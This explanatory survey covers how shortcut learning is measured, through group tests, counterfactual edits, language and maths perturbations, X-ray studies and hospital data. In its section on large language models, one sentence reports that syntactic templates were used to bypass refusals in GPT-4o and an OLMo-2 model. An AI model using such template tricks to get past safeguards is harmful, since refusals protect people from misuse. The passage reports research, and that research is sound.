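A model can do badly on a group for reasons other than a conflict between cue and label. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) distinguish four kinds of subgroup shift in *Change is Hard*. They trained more than 10,000 models, using 20 methods on 12 data sets. They also tested whether giving groups equal influence helped when training either the final layer, which turns features into an answer, or the earlier layers, which extract the features. The last two columns show the change in worst-group accuracy compared with ERM, in percentage points.

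| Kind of shift | Example with cows and camels | Balancing the final layer | Balancing the feature layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | Cows are mostly on grass, camels on sand | +8.1 | −0.3 |
| Class imbalance | There are few camels | +11.9 | −0.2 |
| Attribute imbalance | Few animals of either kind are in snow | 0.0 | +1.1 |
| Attribute generalisation | Snow appears only in the test | −0.4 | −0.4 |

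Existing methods consistently improved results for the first two kinds, but helped little with attribute imbalance and not at all with attribute generalisation. The result for spurious correlations suggests that networks trained with ERM often learn the core feature but give it too little weight in the final layer. Deep feature reweighting (DFR), which retrains only that layer on balanced data, was the best method on Waterbirds when the group labels were unknown. It scored 89.0% on the worst group, compared with 69.1% for ERM.

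Yang and colleagues also found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision, meaning that a larger share of their positive answers were wrong in the case where precision was lowest. In medical diagnosis, such a model could find more of the patients whom an earlier model missed but raise more false alarms.

More recent work confirms that average accuracy is a poor guide to worst-group accuracy. Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, trained classifiers on small selections of the Waterbirds training data. When the selections were random, average accuracy stayed high as they shrank, but worst-group accuracy fell substantially. Models trained on different selections of 10% of the data had similar average accuracy but very different worst-group accuracy.

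### Generative classifiers

Most methods for raising accuracy on the worst group change how much weight training gives to different examples. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, instead changed what the model learns to predict. An ordinary classifier learns the probability of a label given an image. A generative classifier learns how probable an image is given each label, then uses Bayes' rule to choose a label. It has to model the whole image, so it must keep learning other features even after the background predicts most labels.

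For pictures, Li, Kumar and Pathak used diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images. At test time, the classifier adds noise to a photograph and tries to remove it, first assuming the photograph shows a waterbird, then assuming it shows a landbird. It chooses the label that gives the smaller error. They trained every model from scratch and chose settings without using any knowledge of the cue.

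| Data set and measure | ERM | Rebalanced by class | Generative classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, worst group | 32.2% | 31.6% | 79.4% |
| CelebA, worst group | 50.5% | 68.9% | 69.4% |
| CivilComments, worst group | 53.3% | 58.1% | 61.4% |
| FMoW, worst region in later years | 27.5% | 26.1% | 35.8% |
| Camelyon17, new hospital | 78.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |

The generative classifier came first on all five, but the reasons may differ. On Waterbirds, its ID accuracy was also higher (96.8% against 88.8%), and both kinds of classifier showed the same relationship between ID and worst-group accuracy, so much of its gain may come from classifying images better in general. The CelebA result is clearer evidence against reliance on the cue, because worst-group accuracy was 19 points higher than with ERM while ID accuracy was slightly lower. But just rebalancing the classes did almost as well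 there. On CivilComments, worst-group accuracy improved but ID accuracy fell from 90.6% to 79.8%.

### Unnamed cues and missing labels

A group test cannot include a cue that nobody has thought of. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) found such a cue in ImageNet, which researchers had studied for years. Many training photographs of cartons carried a watermark in Chinese characters, often the name of a carton factory. No carton image in the validation set had one, and a standard ResNet-50 recognised only 48% of those cartons, compared with 76% of images overall. Grouping the images by background or texture would not have revealed the watermark's role.

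When Li, Evtimov and colleagues added a similar watermark to every validation image, the ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%. That fall alone could be due to the watermark covering part of the picture, but obstruction cannot explain why accuracy on cartons rose by an average of 26.7 points across the models tested. Even versions of CLIP with no further training on ImageNet gained 12 to 16 points on cartons. Their web training data also contained cartons with watermarks.

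After naming the cue, someone must label it in each example. Dharmasiri and colleagues note that such labels are often unavailable, ambiguous or expensive, so several methods try to avoid using them in training. *Correct-N-Contrast* first trains a model with ERM and treats its predictions as rough labels for the cue. It then trains a second model to represent images of the same class similarly, even when the first model predicted different classes for them. The method reached 88.8% worst-group accuracy on CelebA and came within 0.9 points of group DRO on average across its benchmarks.

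Approximate labels can also help. In another CelebA experiment, Sagawa and colleagues trained group DRO with labels for lipstick instead of gender, along with four irrelevant attributes such as glasses. Its accuracy on the worst of the original groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with gender labels and 37.8% for ERM.

Researchers also use group labels to choose settings, such as when to stop training. Yang and colleagues found that choosing the stopping point by overall accuracy lowered worst-group accuracy by an average of 15.0 points on six data sets, compared with the best possible choice. Choosing it by accuracy on the worst class, which needs no group labels, lowered worst-group accuracy by only 1.8 points. The final test still needs group labels, because nobody can calculate the finished model's worst-group accuracy without them.

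### When there is more than one cue

Correcting a model's reliance on one misleading cue can increase the errors it makes because of another. Li, Evtimov and colleagues built the UrbanCars dataset to study this. The model sorts cars into urban types, such as sedans, and country types, such as trucks. In the training images, the background matches the car's type 95% of the time, and so does an object beside the car, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The two cues are independent given the type, so both match in 90.25% of images, only one matches in 9.5%, and neither matches in 0.25%.

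The worst group is usually one where both the background and the accompanying object are misleading, so worst-group accuracy reveals little about the effect of each cue separately. "A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma" therefore also measures how far accuracy falls below the in-distribution average when only the background is unusual, when only the object is, and when both are. Many methods reduced one of these gaps while widening another, including methods designed to stop models from relying on shortcuts.

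Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, explains how this can happen in a simple linear model where each feature adds or subtracts its log-odds. Suppose a photograph of a cow or camel also contains an object, such as a milk pail or a saddle, that indicates the right animal 90% of the time. Its log-odds are 2.20, compared with 1.73 for the shape and 2.94 for the ground. The next table shows the totals for clearly visible cows. The model answers "cow" when the total is positive.

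| Photograph of a cow | Using all three features | After training the model to ignore objects |
|---|---|---|
| On sand, beside a milk pail | 1.73 − 2.94 + 2.20 = 0.99 (right) | 1.73 − 2.94 = −1.21 (wrong) |
| On sand, beside a saddle | 1.73 − 2.94 − 2.20 = −3.41 (wrong) | 1.73 − 2.94 = −1.21 (wrong) |

The model now gets cows on sand wrong even beside a milk pail, although it gives the ground no more weight than before. Previously, the pail compensated for the misleading ground. A wider gap for one cue therefore does not prove that the model relies on it more. Worst-group accuracy on clearly visible animals stays at 0%, so a researcher who tracked only that number would miss the change.

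Alavi proves that, in this model, removing cues never lowers worst-group accuracy, though it can harm particular groups. Researchers don't have to remove every cue, because the classifier labels every group correctly once the core feature outweighs the remaining cues combined. With cows and camels, removing the ground is not enough, because the object's weight of 2.20 still exceeds the shape's 1.73. In simulations, 98.4% of the predicted losses in individual groups occurred, and deep networks trained on images showed the same pattern.

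### Noisy scores and hard groups

Worst-group accuracy is often measured on few examples. Waterbirds has 5,794 test images. If they had the same proportions as the training data, only about 68 would show waterbirds on land, and a measured accuracy of 60% would have a standard error of about six points. Sagawa and colleagues balanced the backgrounds partly for this reason. This made the group about ten times larger and cut the standard error to about two points, but it was possible only because they were making the images themselves.

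Another problem is that the lowest of many group scores tends to underestimate the model's true accuracy on its worst group. Suppose a model has a true accuracy of 80% on each of 64 groups, and each group has 50 test examples. By chance alone, the lowest score will typically be about 66%.

A similar problem may have affected NICO++, which combines 60 classes with six settings. In tests by Yang and colleagues, three methods had worst-group scores of exactly 25.0% or 33.3%, with no variation over three runs, so the worst group probably contained only a handful of images.

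A group can also have a low score because its examples are hard. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, propose a statistic, K, to separate this difficulty from the effect of a cue. They train one model with ERM and another with extra weight on small groups, then compare the probabilities that the two models assign to the correct labels in the worst test group:

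K = log [P(correct labels | reweighted model) / P(correct labels | ERM model)]

A high K means that discouraging a model from using the cue makes the worst group much easier to classify. K was 2.39 for CelebA, 1.32 for Waterbirds and −0.47 for NICO++. The best method's worst-group accuracy on NICO++ was only 37.8%, but the low K suggests that the cue was not the main reason. K could miss a cue that the reweighted model still used, although the results hardly changed when Bell and colleagues used group DRO instead of reweighting.

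They also found that results on different benchmarks can conflict. In one set of published results, DFR came first on Waterbirds and second to last on NICO++. They argue that the two benchmarks measure different kinds of difficulty. Noise may also have contributed, since DFR came first on both benchmarks when Yang and colleagues withheld the group labels.

Comparing groups within the same class also helps identify the cause of a low score. If a model recognises waterbirds on water but not on land, the difference is stronger evidence that it relies on the background than the low score on land alone. If it does badly on both, the birds may be hard to recognise or too rare in training.

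### What a high score supports

In a task with two classes, following the cue on a conflict case always gives the wrong answer, so the error rate on conflict cases is an upper limit on how often the cue overrides the core feature. The best group DRO model on Waterbirds scored at least 91.4% in every group. Apart from sampling error, then, the background determined its answer on at most 8.6% of the birds in either conflict group. A low score does not measure reliance on the cue, because a model can make errors for other reasons.

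A high worst-group score is therefore evidence that the model does not depend heavily on the named cue, at least for the kinds of background in the test, but it does not show that the model recognises birds in the intended way. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) makes this point about evaluations of shortcut removal in general, which mainly check for known shortcuts. If waterbirds looked larger than landbirds on both backgrounds, a model could sort them by size and score well in all four groups. To detect this, a researcher would have to add size to the group labels or resize individual birds and see whether the model's answers changed.

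## Counterfactual tests: changing one thing in the input

A counterfactual test changes one part of an input, holds the rest fixed and records whether the model's output changes. For example, a tester could resize the birds in the Waterbirds photographs and check whether the model's labels change. This compares two versions of the same photograph, whereas a group test compares accuracy on different photographs, which may differ in ways nobody has noticed.

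### Two kinds of edit

An edit to the cue alone should leave the output the same, while an edit to the core feature alone should change it. Suppose three classifiers all correctly label a photograph of a cow on grass. They would respond to the two edits as follows:

| Classifier | Tester replaces the grass with sand | Tester replaces the cow with a camel |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the shape | "Cow" | "Camel" |
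| Follows the ground | "Camel" | "Cow" |
| Always answers "cow" | "Cow" | "Cow" |

The last row shows why the test needs both edits. A classifier that ignores the photograph responds correctly when the background changes and fails only on the second edit.

The usual measure is the change rate, the share of inputs for which the edit changes the model's answer. If x_i is an original input and x_i′ its edited version, then over n inputs:

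change rate = (1/n) Σ 1[f(x_i′) ≠ f(x_i)]

The bracket equals 1 when the two answers differ and 0 when they match. The rate should be low after an edit to the cue and high after an edit that should reverse the label.

In the worked example, swapping grass and sand changes all of the ground classifier's answers and none of the shape classifier's. A model that follows the ground in half of the photographs has a change rate of 50%. These rates don't depend on p, the share of test photographs in which the ground is right. They would be the same even if shape and ground agreed in every available photograph. Oh and Jin showed that no accuracy record can distinguish the two classifiers in that case. Swapping the ground can, because it creates photographs in which shape and ground conflict.

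The change rate can miss a weaker dependence. Suppose the ground had been right only 75% of the time in training, with shape still right 85% of the time. The best classifier would then follow the shape whenever the two disagreed, so swapping the ground would never change its answer, but it would lower the classifier's confidence in "cow" from 94% to 65%. Testers therefore often record the change in the predicted probability too.

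### Counterfactual invariance

*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* gives the ideal result of a cue edit a formal definition. Let Z be something that should not affect the prediction, and let X(z) be the input that would have existed if Z had taken the value z. A model f is counterfactually invariant to Z if, leaving aside cases of zero probability,

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′.

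Invariance is different from accuracy. The classifier that always answers "cow" is invariant to the ground but correct only half the time. The ground classifier is not invariant, yet it is 90% accurate on shifted data when p is 0.90.

An invariant model can also lose accuracy by ignoring useful information. In one of the paper's examples, a model predicts whether readers will vote a product review helpful, and its predictions should not depend on whether the review is favourable. Enthusiastic customers may write longer, more detailed reviews, which are more helpful. An invariant model has to ignore any detail that comes from enthusiasm, even if that detail helps readers on every website. The paper considers shifts that change only the non-causal link between Z and the label. It proves that the most accurate invariant model therefore does not always perform best in the worst case among these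 shifts. That model does perform best in the worst case if the link is purely spurious and some technical conditions hold.

Nobody can observe how the same customer would have written the review in a different mood, so the paper derives patterns that an invariant model must show in ordinary data. Which pattern applies depends on the causal direction. When the label shapes the text, as when a reviewer writes to explain a star rating, predictions must be independent of Z among examples with the same label. Group tests can check this by comparing groups within a class. When the text shapes the label, as with helpfulness votes, and a hidden common cause links Z to the label, predictions must be independent of Z overall. A model can show either pattern without being invariant, because both patterns describe groups of inputs rather than individual ones.

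In an experiment on Amazon clothing reviews, the researchers altered the words "the" and "a" to carry a marker correlated with the rating. Penalising departures from the correct pattern during training reduced the share of predictions that changed when the marker was switched. The share fell to 1.4%, with little loss of ID accuracy. The researchers also tested models on reviews in which the link between sentiment and the label differed from training. Ordinary models lost accuracy sharply as the link reversed, and one fell below chance. Models trained with the correct penalty lost less accuracy, although their ID accuracy was somewhat lower. Here, reducing reliance on the cue did raise OOD accuracy, because the shifts changed the cue's relationship to the label.

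### Language tests from HANS to contrast sets

Language researchers adopted such tests early, partly because a small change of wording can reverse a sentence's meaning. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) studied models that predict whether one sentence implies another. They suspected that the models predicted an implication whenever the first sentence contained all the words of the second. "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge", but "The actor was paid by the judge" does not, even though it contains the same words.

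The training data encouraged this assumption, since 2,158 examples in MNLI fitted it and 261 contradicted it. Of those 261, 133 had a negation only in the first sentence, so a model could handle them with a second shortcut based on negation and still keep the assumption.

McCoy and colleagues built a test set called HANS, with 30,000 sentence pairs generated from templates. The overlap rule, or one of two narrower versions of it, gives the correct answer for half of the pairs and the wrong answer for the other half. All four models they tested were almost always right on the first half. On the second, they mostly scored below 10%, where guessing would give 50%. BERT scored 84.1% on MNLI but got every pair wrong in which the subject and object had changed places. An average over all of HANS would have been close to 50% and looked like guessing.

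The sentences were not too hard for people. Three linguists averaged 97% accuracy, and crowd workers averaged 76%. The crowd workers did about as well when the first sentence implied the second (75%) as when it did not (77%), so the overlap rule does not explain their mistakes.

McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 similar examples to the training data. BERT then did very well on HANS, but its MNLI score rose only from 84.1% to 84.4%, so the ordinary test barely reflected a large change in how the model judged sentences. The correction was also narrower than it looked. When the researchers withheld from training the passive sentences in which the implication holds, BERT got all of those wrong, probably because it had learned from the remaining passives that passive sentences never imply the other sentence.

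HANS sentences come from templates, so they are simpler than most real text. *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton, 2020) instead used real film reviews, which people edited to reverse the verdict with as few changes as possible. A small recurrent network trained on the original reviews had an accuracy of 79.3% on other originals and 55.7% on the revised versions. BERT's accuracy fell only from 87.4% to 82.2%, so it relied less on the text the editors left unchanged.

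These revisions change the core feature and keep everything else, so nobody has to identify the cue. If a model had learned that horror films get bad reviews, rewriting a negative review of a horror film to be favourable would create a conflict case, even if the editor hadn't thought about genre.

In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020), Gardner and colleagues extended the method to ten data sets. Experts edited test examples to make contrast sets, each a small cluster of near-identical inputs around one test example, usually with different correct answers. Models' accuracy was up to 25% lower on the contrast sets than on the original tests. Gardner and colleagues also measured consistency, the share of clusters in which a model gets every input right. A model that gives the same answer to both inputs in a pair with opposite labels has 50% accuracy and 0%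 consistency on that pair.

### Large language models

Large language models can still learn accidental links between form and content, even though they have seen far more varied text than BERT. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, studied syntactic templates, which are recurring sequences of parts of speech. If questions about geography usually share a template, a model may associate that template with geography. "Where is Paris located?" has the same template as the meaningless "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", and a model that relies on the template may answer "France" to both.

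The nonsense question alone is weak evidence, because it still contains the word "Paris" and a helpful model might infer what the writer meant. A failure on a sensible question in an unfamiliar template is stronger evidence. Shaib and colleagues trained OLMo-2 models on synthetic data that tied templates to subject areas, and found that the link could lower accuracy on questions about named entities. They also found signs of such links in GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick, and used templates to bypass refusals in GPT-4o and an OLMo-2 model.

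Altered mathematics problems test whether a model understands a method or only recognizes the type of question that usually calls for it. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) edited 279 hard competition problems in two ways. One version could still be solved by the original method, while the other had a small change in wording that called for a different method. On the second version, accuracy fell by 16.5 percentage points for OpenAI's o1-mini and 12.9 for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking.

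Some of that loss may occur because the new problems require a more difficult method. Errors in which a model applies the old method to the new problem are better evidence that it relied on the resemblance between the two. Much stronger models have since replaced both of these models, so the figures describe the state of early 2025. The test design is still useful for newer models if testers make the two versions equally difficult.

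### Editing X-rays and adding patches

An image edit can be as simple as swapping the side markers on a COVID-19 X-ray, or it can require a model that generates a new picture. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (Xing, Rasal and colleagues, 2026) used a generator to change the view of an X-ray. The beam usually passes from back to front when patients can stand, and it passes from front to back when they are lying down. The label was pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs).

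The researchers selected real X-rays for training so that the view predicted effusion. At the strongest setting, 81.0% of the back-to-front training images showed effusion, compared with 0.6% of the front-to-back ones. After training classifiers, they generated a version of each test X-ray in the opposite view and counted how often this changed the classifier's prediction about effusion. They also tried three ways of correcting the training data. The table gives the results at the strongest setting. AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random patient with effusion above a random patient without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

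| Training data | AUC on real X-rays | AUC on edited X-rays | Change rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased selection | 0.703 | 0.531 | 0.593 |
| With extra copies of rare combinations | 0.734 | 0.581 | 0.468 |
| With random crops, rotations and similar changes | 0.714 | 0.528 | 0.655 |
| With generated X-rays in the opposite view | 0.712 | 0.683 | 0.115 |

The classifiers in the first and last rows have almost equal AUCs on real X-rays, but their change rates differ by a factor of five. Someone who compared only the AUCs would have had no reason to prefer the classifier that depended much less on the view.

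In a separate experiment with ten strengths of bias, the change rate rose from 11% to 47% as the bias grew, while the AUC on real images fell gradually but stayed between 0.72 and 0.84. Xing and colleagues conclude that counterfactuals can reveal shortcuts that accuracy misses when the test set shares the bias. The results support this only in part, because the AUC also fell. If the real test images had shared the strongest link in the training data, a classifier that used only the view would have had an AUC of about 0.96. The observed AUCs were much lower, which suggests that the link was weaker in the test images and that the fall in AUC may also have been a sign of the shortcut.

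Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) used a simpler edit in *Stable but Wrong*. They trained a classifier on CIFAR-10 and, late in training, added a faint 4×4-pixel patch to the corner of every automobile image. They then added the patch to 9,000 test images that didn't show automobiles. The patch changed 33.5% of the classifier's answers, compared with 1.2% for a copy saved before the patch was introduced.

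The size of this effect depends on the strength of the patch. In preliminary runs, the rate rose by 12.7 percentage points with a fainter patch and 41.8 with a stronger one. The researchers chose a middle strength partly because it raised the rate by at least 30 points. The 33.5% is therefore evidence that the test can detect a planted cue, but it doesn't measure how often models rely on such marks in practice.

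Zhang and colleagues also trained the classifier further on 50 new examples. About half were other objects with the patch and their correct labels, and the rest were automobiles without the patch. The change rate fell by 23.4 points, to about 10%. In a control run with the same images and no patches, it fell by 8.7 points, so more than a third of the improvement came from further training alone. Without the control, the whole improvement would have seemed to come from the counterexamples.

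### What else an edit can change

All of these conclusions depend on the tester having changed only the intended feature. A generator can leave faint traces in a picture, and a classifier may respond to them. Xing and colleagues partly checked for this by flipping, shifting and recolouring the original X-rays. These edits changed the classifiers' answers at a rate that stayed flat as the training bias grew, so the biased classifiers were not just more fragile in general. But those images had not passed through the generator. A stricter control would regenerate each X-ray in its original view and count how often the classifier's answer changed.

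A classifier trained on generated images can also learn to ignore one generator's traces and then appear robust to that generator's edits. Xing and colleagues used different versions of their system for training and testing to reduce this risk, but the versions may still share some faults.

An edit can also alter the core feature. When Xing and colleagues tested their generator, separate classifiers found that it had changed the view in 99.6% of X-rays, but that the effusion status matched the original in only 72.6%. The match was 80.7% for edits to the patient's sex and 82.7% for edits to age. Some mismatches must be errors by the classifiers that checked the edits. But the lower figure for view suggests that this edit also disturbed some signs of effusion, so a classifier being tested could have been right to change its answer on those X-rays.

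Automatic judges can disagree substantially about whether an edit worked. The generator tried to add or remove effusion in a set of X-rays, and six public classifiers scored the same edited images. The measured success rate ranged from 32.0% to 47.2%, depending on the classifier.

Some edits remove real evidence. Rubio and colleagues removed sound below 2 kHz from real and fake recordings, which raised the error cost of every synthetic-speech detector they studied, in one case to more than 70 times its original value. They attribute this to the loss of genuine traces of speech synthesis in that range, so the largest effect in their results is not evidence of a shortcut.

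A third problem is that the edited input may be unlike any real input. Rubio and colleagues, for example, added four seconds of silence or noise to recordings. Detectors trained on recordings with trimmed silences offer a comparison, because they received the same strange inputs. Adding noise to the start of fake recordings raised the detection cost by 42% for one such detector, but to about 67 times its original value for a detector trained without the trimming. Strangeness alone is therefore unlikely to explain the larger increase, although the first detector's training also included added noise and other distortions, which may have prepared it for odd recordings.

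The relative figures exaggerate the practical difference. The first detector's cost rose from 0.203 to about 0.29, and the second's rose from 0.004 to roughly 0.27, so the second detector, which depended on silence, still did no worse than the first on the edited recordings. A large change shows that a model depends on a feature, but a tester also needs the absolute scores to decide which model to use.

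Testers often blank out a region of a picture to see whether the model depends on it. In *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) warn that this can damage the picture's meaning and produce an unnatural image. Their training method instead fills the region with blurred, low-detail or average content taken from the same picture. Such fills make the image look less unnatural but may leave some of the cue behind.

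### Matched edits, expert checks and natural pairs

Any edit disturbs the input, so a test can compare it with an equally large edit elsewhere. *ISAAC* (Tarantino, Kim and colleagues, 2026) does this for models that predict whether a drug will bind to a protein. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a drug usually binds in a pocket formed by some of them. The researchers altered amino acids inside the known pocket, then the same number outside it. If a model predicts binding from the pocket, its prediction should change more after the first edit.

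For each drug and protein, they took the median change in the model's output over many edits of each kind, m_pocket and m_outside, and calculated:

reasoning score = |m_pocket| / (|m_pocket| + |m_outside|)

A score of 0.5 means that the two kinds of edit had equal typical effects. The three models predicted binding about equally well:

| Model | AUC | Reasoning score | With masked amino acids | With similar amino acids substituted |
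|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepConvDTI | 0.876 | 0.414 | 0.402 | 0.427 |
| DeepDTA | 0.907 | 0.441 | 0.427 | 0.448 |
| TAPB | 0.882 | 0.521 | 0.440 | 0.586 |

The most accurate model did not have the highest reasoning score, and the order of the scores was the same for both kinds of edit. But TAPB scored above 0.5 only when the researchers substituted similar amino acids, so the claim that it responds more to the pocket depends on the kind of edit.

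The control edits were also scattered along the chain, whereas the amino acids in the pocket were mostly next to one another. In a network that reads the chain through a sliding window of eight amino acids, altering ten neighbouring amino acids affects 17 windows, while altering ten widely separated ones affects 80. A network could therefore respond more to the outside edits even if it relies on those amino acids no more than on the ones in the pocket. Tarantino and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch and recommend controls arranged along the chain in the same way as the pocket edits. They also note that the pocket annotations may leave out some amino acids that affect binding.

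Experts can also check whether the correct answer is still what the tester thinks it is. The linguists who labelled HANS did this. For generated X-rays, radiologists could label original and edited images without knowing which were which. If they disagreed about effusion after a change of view, the tester could discard those pairs before calculating the change rate.

Natural pairs avoid artificial edits. If a hospital X-rays the same patient lying down and, soon afterwards, standing, the two images differ in view but probably show the same disease. Such pairs are scarce, and the patient's condition may change between images. A looser test uses real images from different people, including some that break the link between view and disease found in the training data. Zhang and colleagues selected chest X-rays so that, in training, every patient with an enlarged heart had a front-to-back image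 and every healthy patient had a back-to-front image. Their classifier scored 97.9% on validation images with the same link. On the test set, it scored 98.2% on images that kept the link and 39.6% on those that broke it. Because the images were real, a generator can't have caused the drop, but the four groups of patients may have differed in more than view.

### Cues that nobody edits

A low change rate is evidence only about the cue the tester edited. Zhang and colleagues could test their patch because they had added it, and they say their method does not discover unknown errors.

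A model can rely on a cue and still give the same answer when that cue is removed, if other cues carry the same information. Imagine a classifier that uses only the scenery and answers "cow" whenever it finds at least two of grass, a hedge and a cloudy sky. In a photograph with all three, removing any one leaves the answer unchanged. A tester who removed them one at a time would record a change rate of zero for each and might wrongly conclude that the classifier ignored the scenery.

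Replacing the cow with a camel would expose this classifier, because it would still answer "cow". Editing the core feature can reveal reliance on cues that nobody has named, provided that the tester knows what the core feature is and can change it cleanly. That is easy with a cow, but when a disease affects an X-ray in several subtle ways, the tester may remove one sign and leave the others. The classifier may then keep its answer because the remaining signs still indicate the disease.

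### Changing features inside the model

Testers can also change the model instead of the input, for example by training it further to give it new beliefs about its grader, or by altering its internal features. A neural network represents each input as a long list of numbers, called activations. A tester who found a pattern of activations that represented grass could suppress it while the network processes a photograph of a cow, then see whether the answer changed. The photograph isn't edited, so this avoids pasted edges and changes to the animal.

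A common tool for finding such patterns is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the activations from a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers name each feature after examining the inputs that activate it. These named features can suggest cues that nobody had thought to edit. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that methods of this kind could detect faulty reasoning even when a model's outputs look correct. It cites a case in which strengthening features related to regular expressions, a notation for searching text, improved a language model's results on coding problems that needed them.

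They also explain why such interventions are not yet dependable tests. Changing one feature often affects several behaviours, and the same change can work on one input and fail on a similar one. Several features may seem to control the same behaviour, with no principled way to choose between them. In one study they cite, a feature for refusing requests, found in a model's activations on chat text, did not carry over when the same model processed ordinary web text. These problems resemble those of an input edit that changes too much or changes the wrong thing.

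Naming a feature can also run into the same problem as accuracy tests when two properties always occur together in the data. Lee and colleagues imagine a translation model that turns "the doctor" into the masculine Spanish form, and a single neuron that controls this choice. Suppose that in the training data all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. The neuron might represent the profession, which would mean the model is inferring gender from someone's job, or it might represent a man, in which case the model may be doing nothing wrong. Suppressing the neuron would change the translation either way, so to find out what it represents, a researcher has to record its activity on sentences about women who are doctors and men who are not.

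## Hospital studies: cues that fail elsewhere and cues that travel

Medical researchers usually test a diagnostic model on images from a hospital that supplied none of its training data. They call this an external test, while an internal test uses new patients from the original hospitals. A new hospital has different scanners, staff and patients, so many cues stop working there. But a cue that comes from how doctors everywhere treat a disease will probably still work.

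### A network that recognised the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% of those from a network in Indiana. The table gives each model's AUC, which measures how well the model ranks patients with pneumonia above those without.

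| Training data | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The model trained on both sources had an AUC of 0.931 on their pooled test images, but 0.733 within one source and 0.805 within the other. The pooled test also compares patients across hospitals, and recognising the hospital is enough to get most of those comparisons right. A rule that ignored the X-ray and ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient had an AUC of 0.861.

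Zech and colleagues trained another network to identify the source of an X-ray, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. Technicians place metal tokens on patients to mark left or right, and the tokens differ between hospitals, but the network could work without them. On average, 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH image were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty.

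This shows that the information was available, but not whether the pneumonia models used it. To test whether they did, the researchers built five training sets, each with a 5% overall rate of pneumonia, and divided the cases differently between the two hospitals in each set.

| Pneumonia rate at NIH | Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Internal AUC | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
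| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

As the hospital became a stronger predictor of the diagnosis, the models did better on internal tests and worse on the Indiana data. Those data included only 39 cases of pneumonia, so each result from them is imprecise, but the pattern is strong evidence that the models used the hospital as a cue.

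The external test worked here because the cue was useless in Indiana. But the model trained on both hospitals still had the highest Indiana AUC of the three models in the first table. The warning sign was its large drop from 0.931, which someone comparing only the Indiana scores would have missed.

### COVID-19 X-rays from separate sources

Early in the pandemic, many teams trained COVID-19 detectors on positive X-rays from one source and negative X-rays from another. Any consistent difference between the sources then predicted the label perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, reproduced this design with two datasets:

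- Dataset I combined 408 X-rays from a COVID-19 collection, taken from scientific papers and websites, with 112,120 from NIH.
- Dataset II combined 1,596 positive X-rays from hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain with 96,270 negative ones from a single hospital in the same region.

DeGrave and colleagues trained models on each of two datasets and tested them on both. The AUC fell from 0.992 on internal tests to 0.76 on external tests in one direction, and from 0.995 to 0.70 in the other. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so the models lost about half of their advantage over guessing in the first case and about 60% in the second.

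The researchers also considered whether the gap arose because the external images were harder to classify. Published X-rays may show unusually clear disease, whereas the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, which can be positive when the lungs look normal. But the gap remained when they counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

They then edited individual X-rays. In one experiment, they swapped the side markers of a positive and a negative image. In another, they moved the shoulders in a negative image to the top corners, where shoulders tended to be in positive images. The probabilities below are converted from the model's log-odds for the example images.

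| Edit | Probability of COVID-19 before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| Negative image receives the positive image's marker | about 1 in a million | 50% |
| Positive image receives the negative image's marker | 99.99% | 98.8% |
| Shoulders in a negative image move to the top corners | about 1 in 76,000 | 0.8% |

For each edit, the researchers made 1,000 random changes of the same size as a control. At most four had a larger effect than the edit. The models therefore responded to markers and shoulders, but none of these edits clearly reversed a diagnosis, so other features must have mattered too.

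### How far the positioning cue travelled

DeGrave and colleagues found that positioning differed between positive and negative X-rays in a similar way in both datasets. A model could therefore learn this cue from one dataset and use it in the other, so some of the external AUC of 0.70 or 0.76 might also come from the cue. They conclude that external testing alone may not detect a badly behaved model.

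The evidence that this cue could travel is moderate. The researchers averaged the images in each of the four collections and found similar differences at the image borders. They acknowledge that those differences could reflect the direction of the X-ray beam or image processing instead of the patient's position. The shoulder edit shows that a model responded to position, but not how much position contributed to the external score. The researchers also conclude that only a minority of the models' performance came from signs of disease, but they reach that conclusion by adding this unmeasured contribution to the half that was lost.

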